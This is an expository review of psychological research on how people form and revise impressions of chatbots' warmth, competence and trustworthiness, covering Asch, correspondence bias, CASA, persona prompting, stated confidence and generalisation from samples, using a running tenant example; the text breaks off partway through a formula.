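# How People Form and Revise Impressions of a Chatbot's Character

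## What people judge when they judge a chatbot's character

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. People who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini soon describe them as they would describe a person, often after only a few replies. They may call a chatbot honest or evasive, kind or cold, clever or limited. An impression is an observer's overall judgement of what a system is like, based on limited evidence. Psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists study how people form impressions of chatbots because people act on them. A user may follow bad advice because they think the chatbot is careful, or ignore a correct warning because they think it is foolish.

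Suppose a tenant pastes her rental contract into a chatbot and asks whether the landlord may keep part of her deposit. The long reply opens with sympathy, goes through the relevant clauses and ends on a firm conclusion. Two turns later she asks for the total of her rent, service charge and parking fee, which are 940, 85 and 60. The chatbot answers 1,185, but the correct total is 1,085. She can easily check this sum herself, unlike the more impressive answer about her deposit.

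### What stands behind a reply

The words on the tenant's screen come from a trained model, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers its developer has set by training on text and on examples of good replies. The model takes in text and produces a continuation piece by piece. The input usually opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the deployer (the company offering the chatbot) writes in advance and that users rarely see. On each turn, the software also feeds in the conversation history, so the reply about the sum depends on the contract and the chatbot's own answer about the deposit as well as on her latest question. A company can keep the same product name while replacing the model underneath. A model's persona is the character it presents in a conversation, under the influence of training, instructions and user.

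A few lines of instruction can change a chatbot's persona considerably. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that set the warmth and competence of a single model, Google's Gemini 2.0, to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Fifty-eight people talked to all nine combinations, and their ratings of the chatbot changed with the prompts although the model stayed the same. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used prompts to make an assistant argue for answers the researchers had picked, including false ones. Participants saw the argument but not the instruction, so they could not tell whether a false answer was planted or the model's own mistake. The tenant likewise can't tell whether her reply is warm because of one line in a system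 prompt.

She can directly observe the chatbot's demeanour, which is the manner of a reply as distinct from its content. Here that means the reply's length, friendliness and assured tone. From demeanour and content together, she may infer a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way across occasions, such as admitting errors when a user points them out. She may also infer a capacity, which is either something the system can do, such as adding three numbers, or a mental power that people credit it with, such as memory or feeling. A cue is any feature of the output or interface that supports such an inference. The inferences differ in how much evidence they need. One wrong total shows that the chatbot can fail at addition, but not whether it fails once in ten tries or once in ten thousand. A single conversation is even weaker evidence of whether it tends to admit mistakes.

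### Warm, cold and clever

Much of what psychologists know about first impressions comes from studies in which people judged other people from very little information. Solomon Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read lists of traits to college students and told them that each list described one person. Ninety students heard "intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical, cautious". Another 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". Everyone wrote a short sketch of the person and then chose between pairs of opposite traits. In the "warm" group, 91% chose "generous" over "ungenerous", while a large majority of the "cold" group chose "ungenerous". Judgements of happiness, humour and popularity also reversed, but judgements of honesty, reliability and seriousness hardly changed.

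Asch took this pattern as evidence that people form an impression of the whole person, in which certain traits are central and determine what the others mean. He used it to argue against two simpler ideas. If an impression were a sum of separate traits, changing one word should change only one term in the sum. If a general liking influenced every judgement, which psychologists call a halo effect, then honesty should have risen along with generosity. Swapping "polite" for "blunt" in the original list had a much weaker effect than swapping "warm" for "cold". But a trait that is central in one list may not be central in another. When "warm" appeared in the list "obedient, weak, shallow, warm, unambitious, vain", one student took the warmth for "a dog-like affection".

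Order mattered as well. Listeners who heard a list running from "intelligent" to "envious" mostly pictured an able person with shortcomings, while those who heard it in reverse mostly pictured someone with serious problems. Asch also ended a list of good traits with "evasive", and most listeners felt a contradiction. Some played the word down or ignored it, while others changed their whole impression of the person. The tenant's wrong sum relates to the deposit advice in much the same way as "evasive" did to that list.

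Asch's experiment did not show that warmth outweighs ability, though textbooks often cite it for that. Nauts and colleagues (2014), in a replication also titled *Forming Impressions of Personality*, reran the key conditions online with 1,023 people. Among those given the "warm" list, 55.3% ranked "intelligent" as the trait that mattered most to their impression and 19.5% ranked "warm" first, about the share expected by chance. Replacing "warm" with "cold" still made descriptions less positive, lowering the average count of positive minus negative words from 3.24 to 1.77, while replacing "polite" with "blunt" made no detectable difference. FORRT's record for *Forming impressions of personality*, part of a public atlas of replications, lists this study as "failed". That label fits the textbook claim but is harsh on Asch, who never claimed that warmth came first.

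Later researchers reduced such results to two dimensions. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, define warmth as whether someone seems to mean well and competence as whether they seem able to act on their intentions. In studies they review by the psychologist Bogdan Wojciszke, the two together accounted for 82% of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behaviour. Fiske and colleagues argue that warmth comes first, citing evidence from other tasks. For example, people who see a face for a tenth of a second judge its trustworthiness more reliably than its competence. They also place honesty and sincerity under warmth, which fits poorly with the 1946 finding that the word "warm" did not affect judgements of honesty. A chatbot that seems friendly may therefore not seem truthful.

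Bad news also affects judgements of warmth and competence differently. According to Fiske and colleagues, a single mean act can destroy a reputation for warmth, because people assume that anyone can be nice when it benefits them. A reputation for competence survives a few mistakes, as the absent-minded professor's does. By that rule, if the tenant already thinks the chatbot competent, she should still think so after it gets the sum wrong. But the rule describes judgements of people, who make familiar kinds of mistakes. Few people who can read a lease would get 940 plus 85 plus 60 wrong, so the rule may not apply to the chatbot.

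### Character or circumstance

People tend to explain others' behaviour by their character. In *The Correspondence Bias*, Gilbert and Malone (1995) define this bias as inferring lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation already explains. They trace the classic demonstration to a 1967 study by Ned Jones and Victor Harris, in which subjects read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some subjects were told that the writer had chosen the side, others that a debate coach had assigned it. Even those who knew about the coach took a pro-Castro essay as a sign, though a much weaker one, that the writer favoured Castro. Ten years later, Lee Ross used the term "fundamental attribution error" for the broader tendency to underestimate the influence of situations.

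Whether it is an error is in dispute. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, object that the charge assumes situations which fully determine what people do, and few situations are like that. They write the probability *a* that a person performs an act as

log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*

where *s* is the push of the situation and *d* the push of the person's disposition. In their example, a museum visitor with *d* = 1 and nobody watching puts money in the donation jar 73% of the time. A watchful attendant, worth *s* = 1.5, raises the figure to 92%. A gift made under the attendant's eye is weaker evidence of generosity than a gift made in an empty room, but it is evidence, since some visitors would still walk past. The same goes for essays. Walker and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer than 70% of students complied when told to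 defend a school policy. Suppose that half of all writers support Castro, that every supporter writes the essay on request and that 70% of opponents do. A pro-Castro essay then raises the chance that its writer is a supporter from 50% to about 59%. A mild inference from an assigned essay is sound reasoning.

The defence requires an observer who has some idea of *s*. The readers in 1967 knew about the coach, and the museum visitor's observer can see the attendant. A chatbot's user usually doesn't know what the system prompt contains, and Gilbert and Malone list unawareness of the situation as one cause of the bias. They also say that attribution theories treat the skin as the border between person and situation, but a chatbot has no skin. An instruction to be friendly is an outside pressure on the model, but it is also part of the product the tenant talks to, and it will probably still be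 there tomorrow. So whether the friendliness belongs to "the chatbot" depends on whether she is judging the model or the product.

### From people to machines

*Just Like a Human?* (Plagge and Jucks, 2025) defines anthropomorphism roughly as attributing human characteristics, intentions or emotions to things that are not human. People have anthropomorphized chatbots since at least ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s. They can do so without believing, on reflection, that the machine is a person.

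The correspondence bias also applies to machines, and may be stronger for them than for humans. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, showed 231 American adults a one-minute speech for or against legal medical marijuana. The speaker was either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot, and viewers were told whether the speaker had chosen the position or been assigned it. They then guessed the speaker's true attitude on a scale from 1 (opposes) to 7 (supports). After a speech against legalisation, an unpopular view, they rated the human at 3.89 and the robot at 2.56. Whether the position was chosen or assigned made no significant difference. The probabilistic defence does little to justify these ratings, because a robot reciting a script could not have refused, though some viewers may have been guessing its programmers' attitude. The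 results may not hold for today's chatbots, because the experiment predates them and Pepper has a face and arms.

Plagge and Jucks used a method closer to the 1946 one. They gave 307 students in Germany a written description of a university advice chatbot, in humanlike or technical wording, with or without sentences about its kindness. The kindness sentences raised warmth ratings from about 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, while humanlike wording had no measurable effect. The result is weaker than it looks because the kind version described the chatbot as warm and trustworthy, and students were then asked to rate it on those same traits. The students also never talked to the chatbot.

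Kadambi and colleagues had people talk to their chatbot. Going from minimal to maximal warmth made it seem 1.3 points more human-like, out of seven, while competence had no detectable effect on human-likeness. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. A chatbot can evidently seem more like a person without seeming much more reliable, at least to a sample with an average age of 21.

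### What studies measure

In the oldest measure, trait ratings, people rate how warm, honest or intelligent a system seems. Other questionnaires cover mental capacities. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, had participants rate 40 of these on seven-point scales, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. A third kind of study measures trust, which *LLM or Human?* (2026) treats as an attitude towards relying on a system under uncertainty. The paper separates trust from reliance (what people do) and trustworthiness (how good the system is). Researchers measure reliance by counting how often people accept the system's answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that a high count isn't necessarily good, since people may be accepting wrong advice.

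These measures often give different results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported trust correlated at 0.425 with the tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reported low trust in AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. According to the paper, doubts about competence determine trust, while reliance also depends on social factors, such as how easy a source is to approach.

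How much people rely on a system also does not always reflect how good it is. Jones and colleagues found that people who learned the right answer after each conversation followed a helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time, and the helpful one did no better. In the first two of the four experiments, the researchers measured reliance using the final question, which was one the participant had felt least sure about. People with no firm answer of their own may take advice from a source they think is poor, so a reliance score partly reflects how much people know without help.

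Even on a questionnaire, people's answers to one item can change while their answers to another do not. When Chen and colleagues showed people short videos presenting language models as machines or as tools, people's trust in the models and general feelings towards them changed, but their ratings of the models' mental capacities did not. In a follow-up study, people who credited the models with more cognitive powers, such as remembering, agreed with the models' answers more often. There was no clear sign of this for emotional powers.

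*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) notes that people can attribute a mind to a chatbot without saying so, and can say so without believing it. Records of real conversations don't resolve this, because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users type next but reveal little about private beliefs or later decisions. People also vary in how committed they are to such beliefs. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes users who keep believing in a chatbot's consciousness for comfort or company, but only as far as they can justify the belief to themselves. In the same afternoon, the tenant could rate the chatbot as warm, doubt its arithmetic, deny that it understands anything and send her landlord the letter it drafted.

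Several accounts try to explain how users form an impression of a chatbot's character. One is that its style and manner trigger the social responses people give one another. Another is that users learn its character by generalising from samples of its behaviour. Sociologists have proposed that people fit a chatbot to a type they already know, and also that the user and chatbot create its apparent character together, turn by turn. Affect control theory, a mathematical branch of sociology, predicts impressions from the labels people attach to actors and acts. Sceptics doubt that a chatbot has a stable character to perceive. These accounts differ on whether a label changes how people judge the same output, whether judgements shift with task and setting or carry over between systems, and what makes people revise them. They also differ on whether auditors, who test systems methodically, judge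 any better than users do.

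## The view that style and manner trigger social responses

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University began repeating experiments from social psychology with a computer in place of one of the people. They concluded that people apply social rules to any machine that gives humanlike cues, even when they know it is a machine. Researchers call this account "computers are social actors", or CASA. If it is right, the tenant's chatbot seems kind because its wording sets off the same reactions as a kind person's would, and knowing that it is a program does little to prevent those reactions.

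### Politeness to a computer

Reeves and Nass (1996) observe that people are polite to someone who asks about themselves. If either author called to ask how you liked their book, you would probably say it was fine, but you might be franker with someone else who asked. Their group at Stanford wanted to know whether people are also polite to a computer that asks about itself.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the original experiment in detail because she repeated it. A student sat at a desktop computer, read 20 facts about American culture and took a test of 12 questions. The computer reported that 8 answers were right and praised its own teaching. The student then rated the sessions on adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "warm". Ten students gave these ratings on the computer that had taught them, and ten on an identical one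 in another room. The first group's ratings averaged 5.6 and the second's 4.5. Ratings also varied less in the first group, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The computer never called itself "I" or mentioned feelings, and the students used computers every day. Nobody asked them whether computers have feelings, so the result doesn't depend on what they would have admitted to believing.

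*Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) reports another experiment, which varied a computer's manner but kept its information the same. Forty-eight people, classed by a personality test as dominant or submissive, worked on a problem with a computer. One version used assertions and commands, sounded confident and always went first. The other used questions and suggestions, sounded unsure and went second. People recognised the difference in dominance but overall rated the two versions about equally friendly and competent. When the computer's style matched their own personality, they rated it friendlier and more competent, as people tend to do with each other, and were also more satisfied with their own performance.

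Nass and Reeves offered an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, anything that talked, praised or took turns was another person, so a quick social reaction was always appropriate. Brains have not had time to develop a separate reaction to machines. Heyselaar quotes them as saying that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic", which they held to be true of all people, whatever their age or knowledge. They distinguished this automatic response from anthropomorphism, which they defined as a conscious belief that a machine has human characteristics. Nass and Moon later called such responses mindless, meaning that people carry over habits like politeness without thinking about whether they apply.

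The best evidence for this bold account is that such slight cues were enough to trigger social responses. If people can attribute a personality to a computer because of a few commands on a screen, they should readily attribute one to a chatbot that sympathises with a tenant about her landlord.

### When the effect fails

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 people, whose average age was 22.7. Both groups gave an average score of 5.7, and their answers varied about equally. She concludes that CASA may hold only for technology that is still new. Students in the early 1990s mostly used computers for word processing and email, and a machine that taught and congratulated them was new.

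The original difference may also have been partly or wholly chance, since each group had ten people. Heyselaar suggests another explanation, that people now assume computers share data online, in which case her participants may have been polite to both machines. Her numbers are compatible with that, since 5.7 is much closer to the polite group's score in the original study than to the frank group's. But Stanford undergraduates in the 1990s and Dutch participants in 2022 may use rating scales differently.

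Defenders of the account can reply that chatbots are still new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* makes this argument, and adds that chatbots give more advanced social cues than a desktop computer could. The reply would be more convincing if someone had said in advance how to tell when a technology stops being new. Heyselaar counts a text chatbot from 2003 and robots from 2021 as no longer novel because experiments with them found no effect, yet she lists today's chatbots and robots as emerging technology. If novelty is judged by the results of experiments, it explains very little about those results.

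Some evidence suggests the effect is weakening. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* reports a near-replication of a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, humanlike voice. The style still increased people's sense of social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. However, replications often find smaller effects even when the underlying effect has not changed. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that the effect persists among people aged 43 to 51 but finds none among those aged 18 to 29, and attributes the difference to familiarity.

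If familiarity had dulled young people's reactions, a humanlike cue should affect them less than it affects older people. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,530 American adults and a simulated language model. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, found the system less humanlike and less trustworthy than older people did. But adding a spoken voice to the text made the system seem more humanlike and more accurate, and there was no sign that this effect differed between generations. Young people may start with a lower opinion of chatbots and still react to the cues. The system's use of "I" rather than "the system" to refer to itself, supposedly a powerful cue, made no consistent difference at any age.

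### Changing a chatbot's manner

Early experimenters had to script every line, but researchers can now change a chatbot's manner with a prompt. They usually describe that manner using the "Big Five" human personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These terms may not suit chatbots perfectly. In an earlier study, researchers gathered 147 personality descriptors from 86 people who used a chatbot built on GPT-3, one of the first large language models, and found that models of human personality only partly fitted the descriptors.

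In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) asked 190 people to read screenshots of a chatbot answering three questions: which landmarks to visit in Iceland, how to make garlic lemon spaghetti, and what happens in a film. GPT-4 had written plain answers and rewritten them in the style of a person high or low in one personality trait. Each participant saw a high, a low and a plain version for a single trait, and rated how credible the information was on a seven-point scale.

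| Trait | Credibility when high | Credibility when low |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |
| Openness (no significant difference) | 4.87 | 5.06 |

Conscientiousness had by far the largest effect, but it is also the trait for which manner is hardest to separate from content. The conscientious recipe gave exact measurements and a time for each step, while the careless one told the cook to "chop up a few cloves" of garlic. That detail would make the first recipe more believable even without a social reaction. The results for agreeableness are a little easier to read as effects of tone, since the agreeable version mainly added encouragement. Few experiments separate the manner of a reply from its evidence, though a study of older adults, discussed later with tasks and settings, does.

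In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) had 150 American adults spend up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They set all five of the chatbot's personality traits together to low, medium or high, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. The medium version did best, averaging 4.31 out of 5 for intelligence, against 3.88 for the low version and 3.82 for the high one. Trust, out of 7, averaged 5.79 for medium, 5.30 for low and 5.52 for high. The medium version clearly beat the low one on all six measures, but it clearly beat the high one only on intelligence and likeability.

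Rahman and Desai describe this as an inverted U, in which a moderate amount of personality works best, though I am wary of the word "amount".

A chatbot set to low on all five traits is careless, withdrawn, disagreeable and anxious, so its personality is unpleasant rather than weakly expressed. The experiment also varied the traits together, so it can't show which of them people disliked.

Rahman and Desai also tested the old finding that people prefer a computer like themselves. Participants whose own traits were closer to the chatbot's rated it higher, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. But most of this advantage disappeared after they controlled for which chatbot each person had used. The earlier studies they review had mixed results, and people preferred a character unlike themselves in one study that Nass himself co-wrote.

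The experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, which found that warmth made a chatbot seem human and competence made it trusted, also tested two kinds of empathy by varying the prompts for 57 other participants. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone feels, and affective empathy means sharing the feeling. Raising cognitive empathy from minimal to maximal increased trust by 0.5 points out of seven, while affective empathy had no detectable effect on trust. Both made the chatbot seem more human. As in *Vibe Check*, more was not always better, since nearly all the gains from warmth and empathy came between the minimal and medium settings. The tenant's chatbot may gain more credibility by showing that it has understood her problem than by saying how sorry it is.

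All these studies measured opinions. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) also measured donations. Each of 360 participants talked about a charity with one of eight chatbots, which were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after talking to them, yet tended to donate more. Genç and colleagues suspect that the low mood itself made people comply. This finding is tentative, because the eight personalities had no effect on donations when compared as whole personalities rather than trait by trait. Still, a chatbot that makes a worse impression evidently doesn't always have less influence.

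### Length and stated confidence

The reply the tenant got about her deposit was long and ended on a firm conclusion. Both features make an answer seem more likely to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured these effects in experiments with 301 Americans, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

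A language model assigns a probability to its chosen answer, a kind of confidence that users normally don't see. Steyvers and colleagues compared this probability with people's estimates in two ways. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% are correct, the difference is 30 points. People were much worse calibrated than the models, and they were mostly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions.

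The researchers measured discrimination by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

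In further experiments, the researchers had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also varied length, from a bare statement of about 9 words to explanations with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Each step up in stated confidence or length raised people's estimates. The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with them and 0.57 with the bare statement, which is no real difference.

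Byeon and colleagues, by contrast, found that word count had no effect on credibility. The two results probably conflict less than they seem. Byeon and colleagues kept all answers under half a page, and their statistical model controlled for how conscientious each chatbot seemed. Since the conscientious answers were also longer, averaging 208 words against 141 for the careless ones, this control may have hidden any effect of length. Steyvers and colleagues varied length directly and over a much wider range, so their study is the better test of its effect.

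They also tried a remedy, keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Participants became better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers, but their final answers did not improve because most knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right 39%.

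These results seem to conflict with the 1995 experiment, where participants rated the confident computer no more competent than the hesitant one. With only 48 participants, that study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its participants also rated competence in general, whereas Steyvers and colleagues asked about one answer at a time. A reader can reasonably doubt an answer that opens with "I am not sure" without thinking its source less competent.

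### What shows in a short reply

A chatbot can convey some traits in very few words. Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer (2024), in *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*, showed 168 people short comments by chatbots. Adding friendly touches such as "Great!" or "I'm glad" changed ratings on most of the Big Five personality traits and made the chatbot seem warmer and more humanlike. Opening with a question that summed up the other person's comment changed only perceived neuroticism. Neither kind of cue affected perceived competence or trust.

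In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026) chose extraversion and conscientiousness for their experiment because these traits are comparatively visible in short text. Extraversion shows in energy and initiative, and conscientiousness in structure and careful checking. However, according to the research that Rahman and Desai review, it is difficult to make a text chatbot convincingly introverted, perhaps because a program that answers every message promptly and at length never seems shy.

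In the study by Byeon and colleagues, readers could tell the high version of every trait, including openness and neuroticism, from the low one with half a page of text. But the plain version did not always fall between the two. Readers found it even less neurotic than the version GPT-4 had written to be low in neuroticism. A chatbot's ordinary manner is already so calm that a designer has little room to make it calmer.

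All these studies measure whether readers notice the style that the researchers asked for. They do not show whether readers can predict how the system will behave later. A chatbot can sound careful in one reply without tending to check its facts.

### Is the response automatic?

Experiments on manner leave little doubt that cues matter. Nass and Reeves also claimed that the response is automatic and universal. They distinguished it from anthropomorphism, which they described as consciously treating a machine as a person. That takes effort, they argued, so people stop doing it when they are tired or distracted, while the automatic response continues. Researchers could test this by giving half their participants a second task and checking whether a chatbot's tone affects them as much as it affects the other half.

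The experiments on chatbot manner described here all asked people for ratings after they had read the chatbot's words or talked to it, with time to think. Someone who rates a chatbot as warm may only be describing its wording, much as one might call a letter warm. The politeness experiment was a better test of whether social responses are automatic, because it looked for a social habit that made no sense on reflection, but it failed with desktop computers.

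Other results suggest that the social response is not purely automatic. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to make a good impression when they believed their interviewer was human than when they believed it was a computer, so what people believe about the speaker matters too. In the search study, extraversion lowered a chatbot's credibility, although Byeon and colleagues had predicted the opposite from research on human speakers. If people simply applied to chatbots the rules they use for each other, that prediction should have held.

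Lombard and Xu propose a compromise in which people anthropomorphise both mindlessly and mindfully. This is plausible, but it predicts little unless they can say beforehand which process will operate. Otherwise they could call any social response mindless if the person was distracted or mindful if the person was reflecting, and no result could count against the theory.

The effects of length and confidence may reflect reasonable inferences from experience with people rather than social reactions. In ordinary conversation, people who say they are unsure are more often wrong, and people who can explain something at length often understand it. Applying these rules to a chatbot goes wrong because a language model can produce a long, confident explanation as easily for a false answer as for a true one.

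Feedback could help to separate the two explanations. If the tenant trusts long answers because length has usually been a good sign, finding that the chatbot's long answers are often wrong should make her trust them less. An automatic reaction should persist whatever she learns. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed a consistently wrong assistant far less often once they saw the correct answers, which shows that feedback changes reliance. The experiments did not test whether feedback also reduces how much a confident tone sways people.

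## The view that people generalise from samples of behaviour

Users cannot ask a chatbot every question in advance, so they have to guess from a few answers how it will handle the rest. On this view, an impression is a prediction that people make from a sample, which is how they learn about most things. The tenant has seen the chatbot give a convincing answer about her deposit and get a sum wrong. If she now asks how much notice she must give, she has to decide which of the two is the better guide to how reliable the reply will be.

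### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put this guess into mathematical form. Let *f* be a model and *x* a question. Before seeing the model do anything, a person gives some probability, *b*(*x* | *f*), that it will answer *x* correctly. The person then sees its answer to a different question, *x*′, and the probability becomes *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*). The rule that leads people from what they saw to the new probability is the human generalisation function. The change in belief is

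Δ(*x* | *x*′, *f*) = *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

If the tenant thought the chatbot had an 80% chance of getting her notice period right before it got the sum wrong, and a 60% chance afterwards, then Δ is −0.2.

These beliefs matter because they affect which questions people ask. Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions and calculate

Σ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the weight of question *x* in the test and *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When people choose the questions, the performance they get is

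Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of question *x* among those they bring to model *f*. The only difference is that *h* depends on the model, but that is enough to reverse a ranking.

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who works out the first model's limits asks it only arithmetic questions and gets only correct answers. The same user sees the second model handle advanced calculus and trusts it with all of mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers are wrong. The second model therefore has a worse record in use, even though it is at least as good as the first on every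 question.

It is less clear whether she is worse off. Say she has 100 questions of each kind. The first model answers 100 correctly and leaves 200 open, while the second answers 200 correctly and 100 incorrectly. She is worse off with the second only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps. That is often true in medicine or law, but seldom when she wants dinner ideas.

The researchers ran an online survey to learn how people generalise. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and estimated again. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from school subjects and law to logic puzzles. In a pilot that paired questions at random, most pairs did not change respondents' beliefs. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to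 find pairs that would, and asked mostly about those.

Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that considered only whether the earlier answer was right. So people generalise consistently, and the content of the questions matters. A wrong answer was also more likely to change beliefs than a right one. In one of the paper's examples, getting a basic question about colour right does not make people think a model is better at chemistry, but getting it wrong makes them think it is worse.

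Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models with these expectations, using BERT's estimates instead of asking people. Their score rises when people expect success where the model succeeds and failure where it fails, and it can give extra weight to the failures. With equal weights, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a small model, scored lowest, at 0.466. With weights suited to someone who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure, their order reversed, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and Alpaca at 0.392. The paper concludes that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

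This is thin evidence for such a striking claim. The gap is only 0.013, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The researchers also divided each model's score by the highest it could have reached, so making fewer mistakes did not raise GPT-4's score. It is safer to conclude that people were no better at predicting GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's. This is plausible because people mostly see right answers from a model that is usually right, which raises their expectations even for the questions it will get wrong.

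All eight models are now old, and later work is mixed. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats a model as interpolating between scattered known points on a rough landscape. Scale adds points and raises average quality, but gaps remain, and users who see only the average can't tell where the gaps are. In the mathematical model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), workers who overrate an AI put in too little effort, so over some range a larger AI lowers joint performance. Both papers are theoretical, so they show what could happen but don't measure how often it does.

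*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tried to predict models' unseen decisions from a single belief inferred from their other answers. This worked much worse for less capable models, which suggests that newer ones give an observer more to generalise from. But those predictions came from a statistical model fitted to many responses, and people do less well. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

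### One ability or several

How far a person generalises depends on how closely related they think a system's abilities are. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, studied this with item response theory, the mathematics behind many school tests. In the theory's simplest form, the number of questions someone gets right depends on *a* − *d*, their ability minus the questions' difficulty. The researchers applied the same equation to people's beliefs about others' scores.

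Each of 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and a partner's, who was either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the true scores. The researchers had chosen human and AI partners with similar accuracy on each topic, so any difference between the estimates for human and AI partners came from the participants.

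Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. Participants who saw the scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Participants learned something about strengths and weaknesses, since an equation with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than one with a single ability. But they thought the AI's abilities were far more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. When a weak AI partner scored badly in the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. After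 16 rounds of feedback, their estimates for different topics were still too close together.

The language models in this study were weak by current standards, and trivia is a narrow test, but the finding is still evidence against the view that people simply treat a chatbot as a person. Participants expected the AI's ability to be more uniform than a human partner's. They also judged human partners partly by comparison with themselves, but showed little sign of doing so with AI partners. If the tenant reasons the same way, the chatbot's wrong sum should lower her opinion of it a good deal, because she would take the error as evidence about a general ability that also covers leases.

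### Borrowing human difficulty

The sum is a special kind of mistake, because almost any adult would get it right. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for humans. They write the difficulty that a person perceives as

perceived AI difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × true AI difficulty

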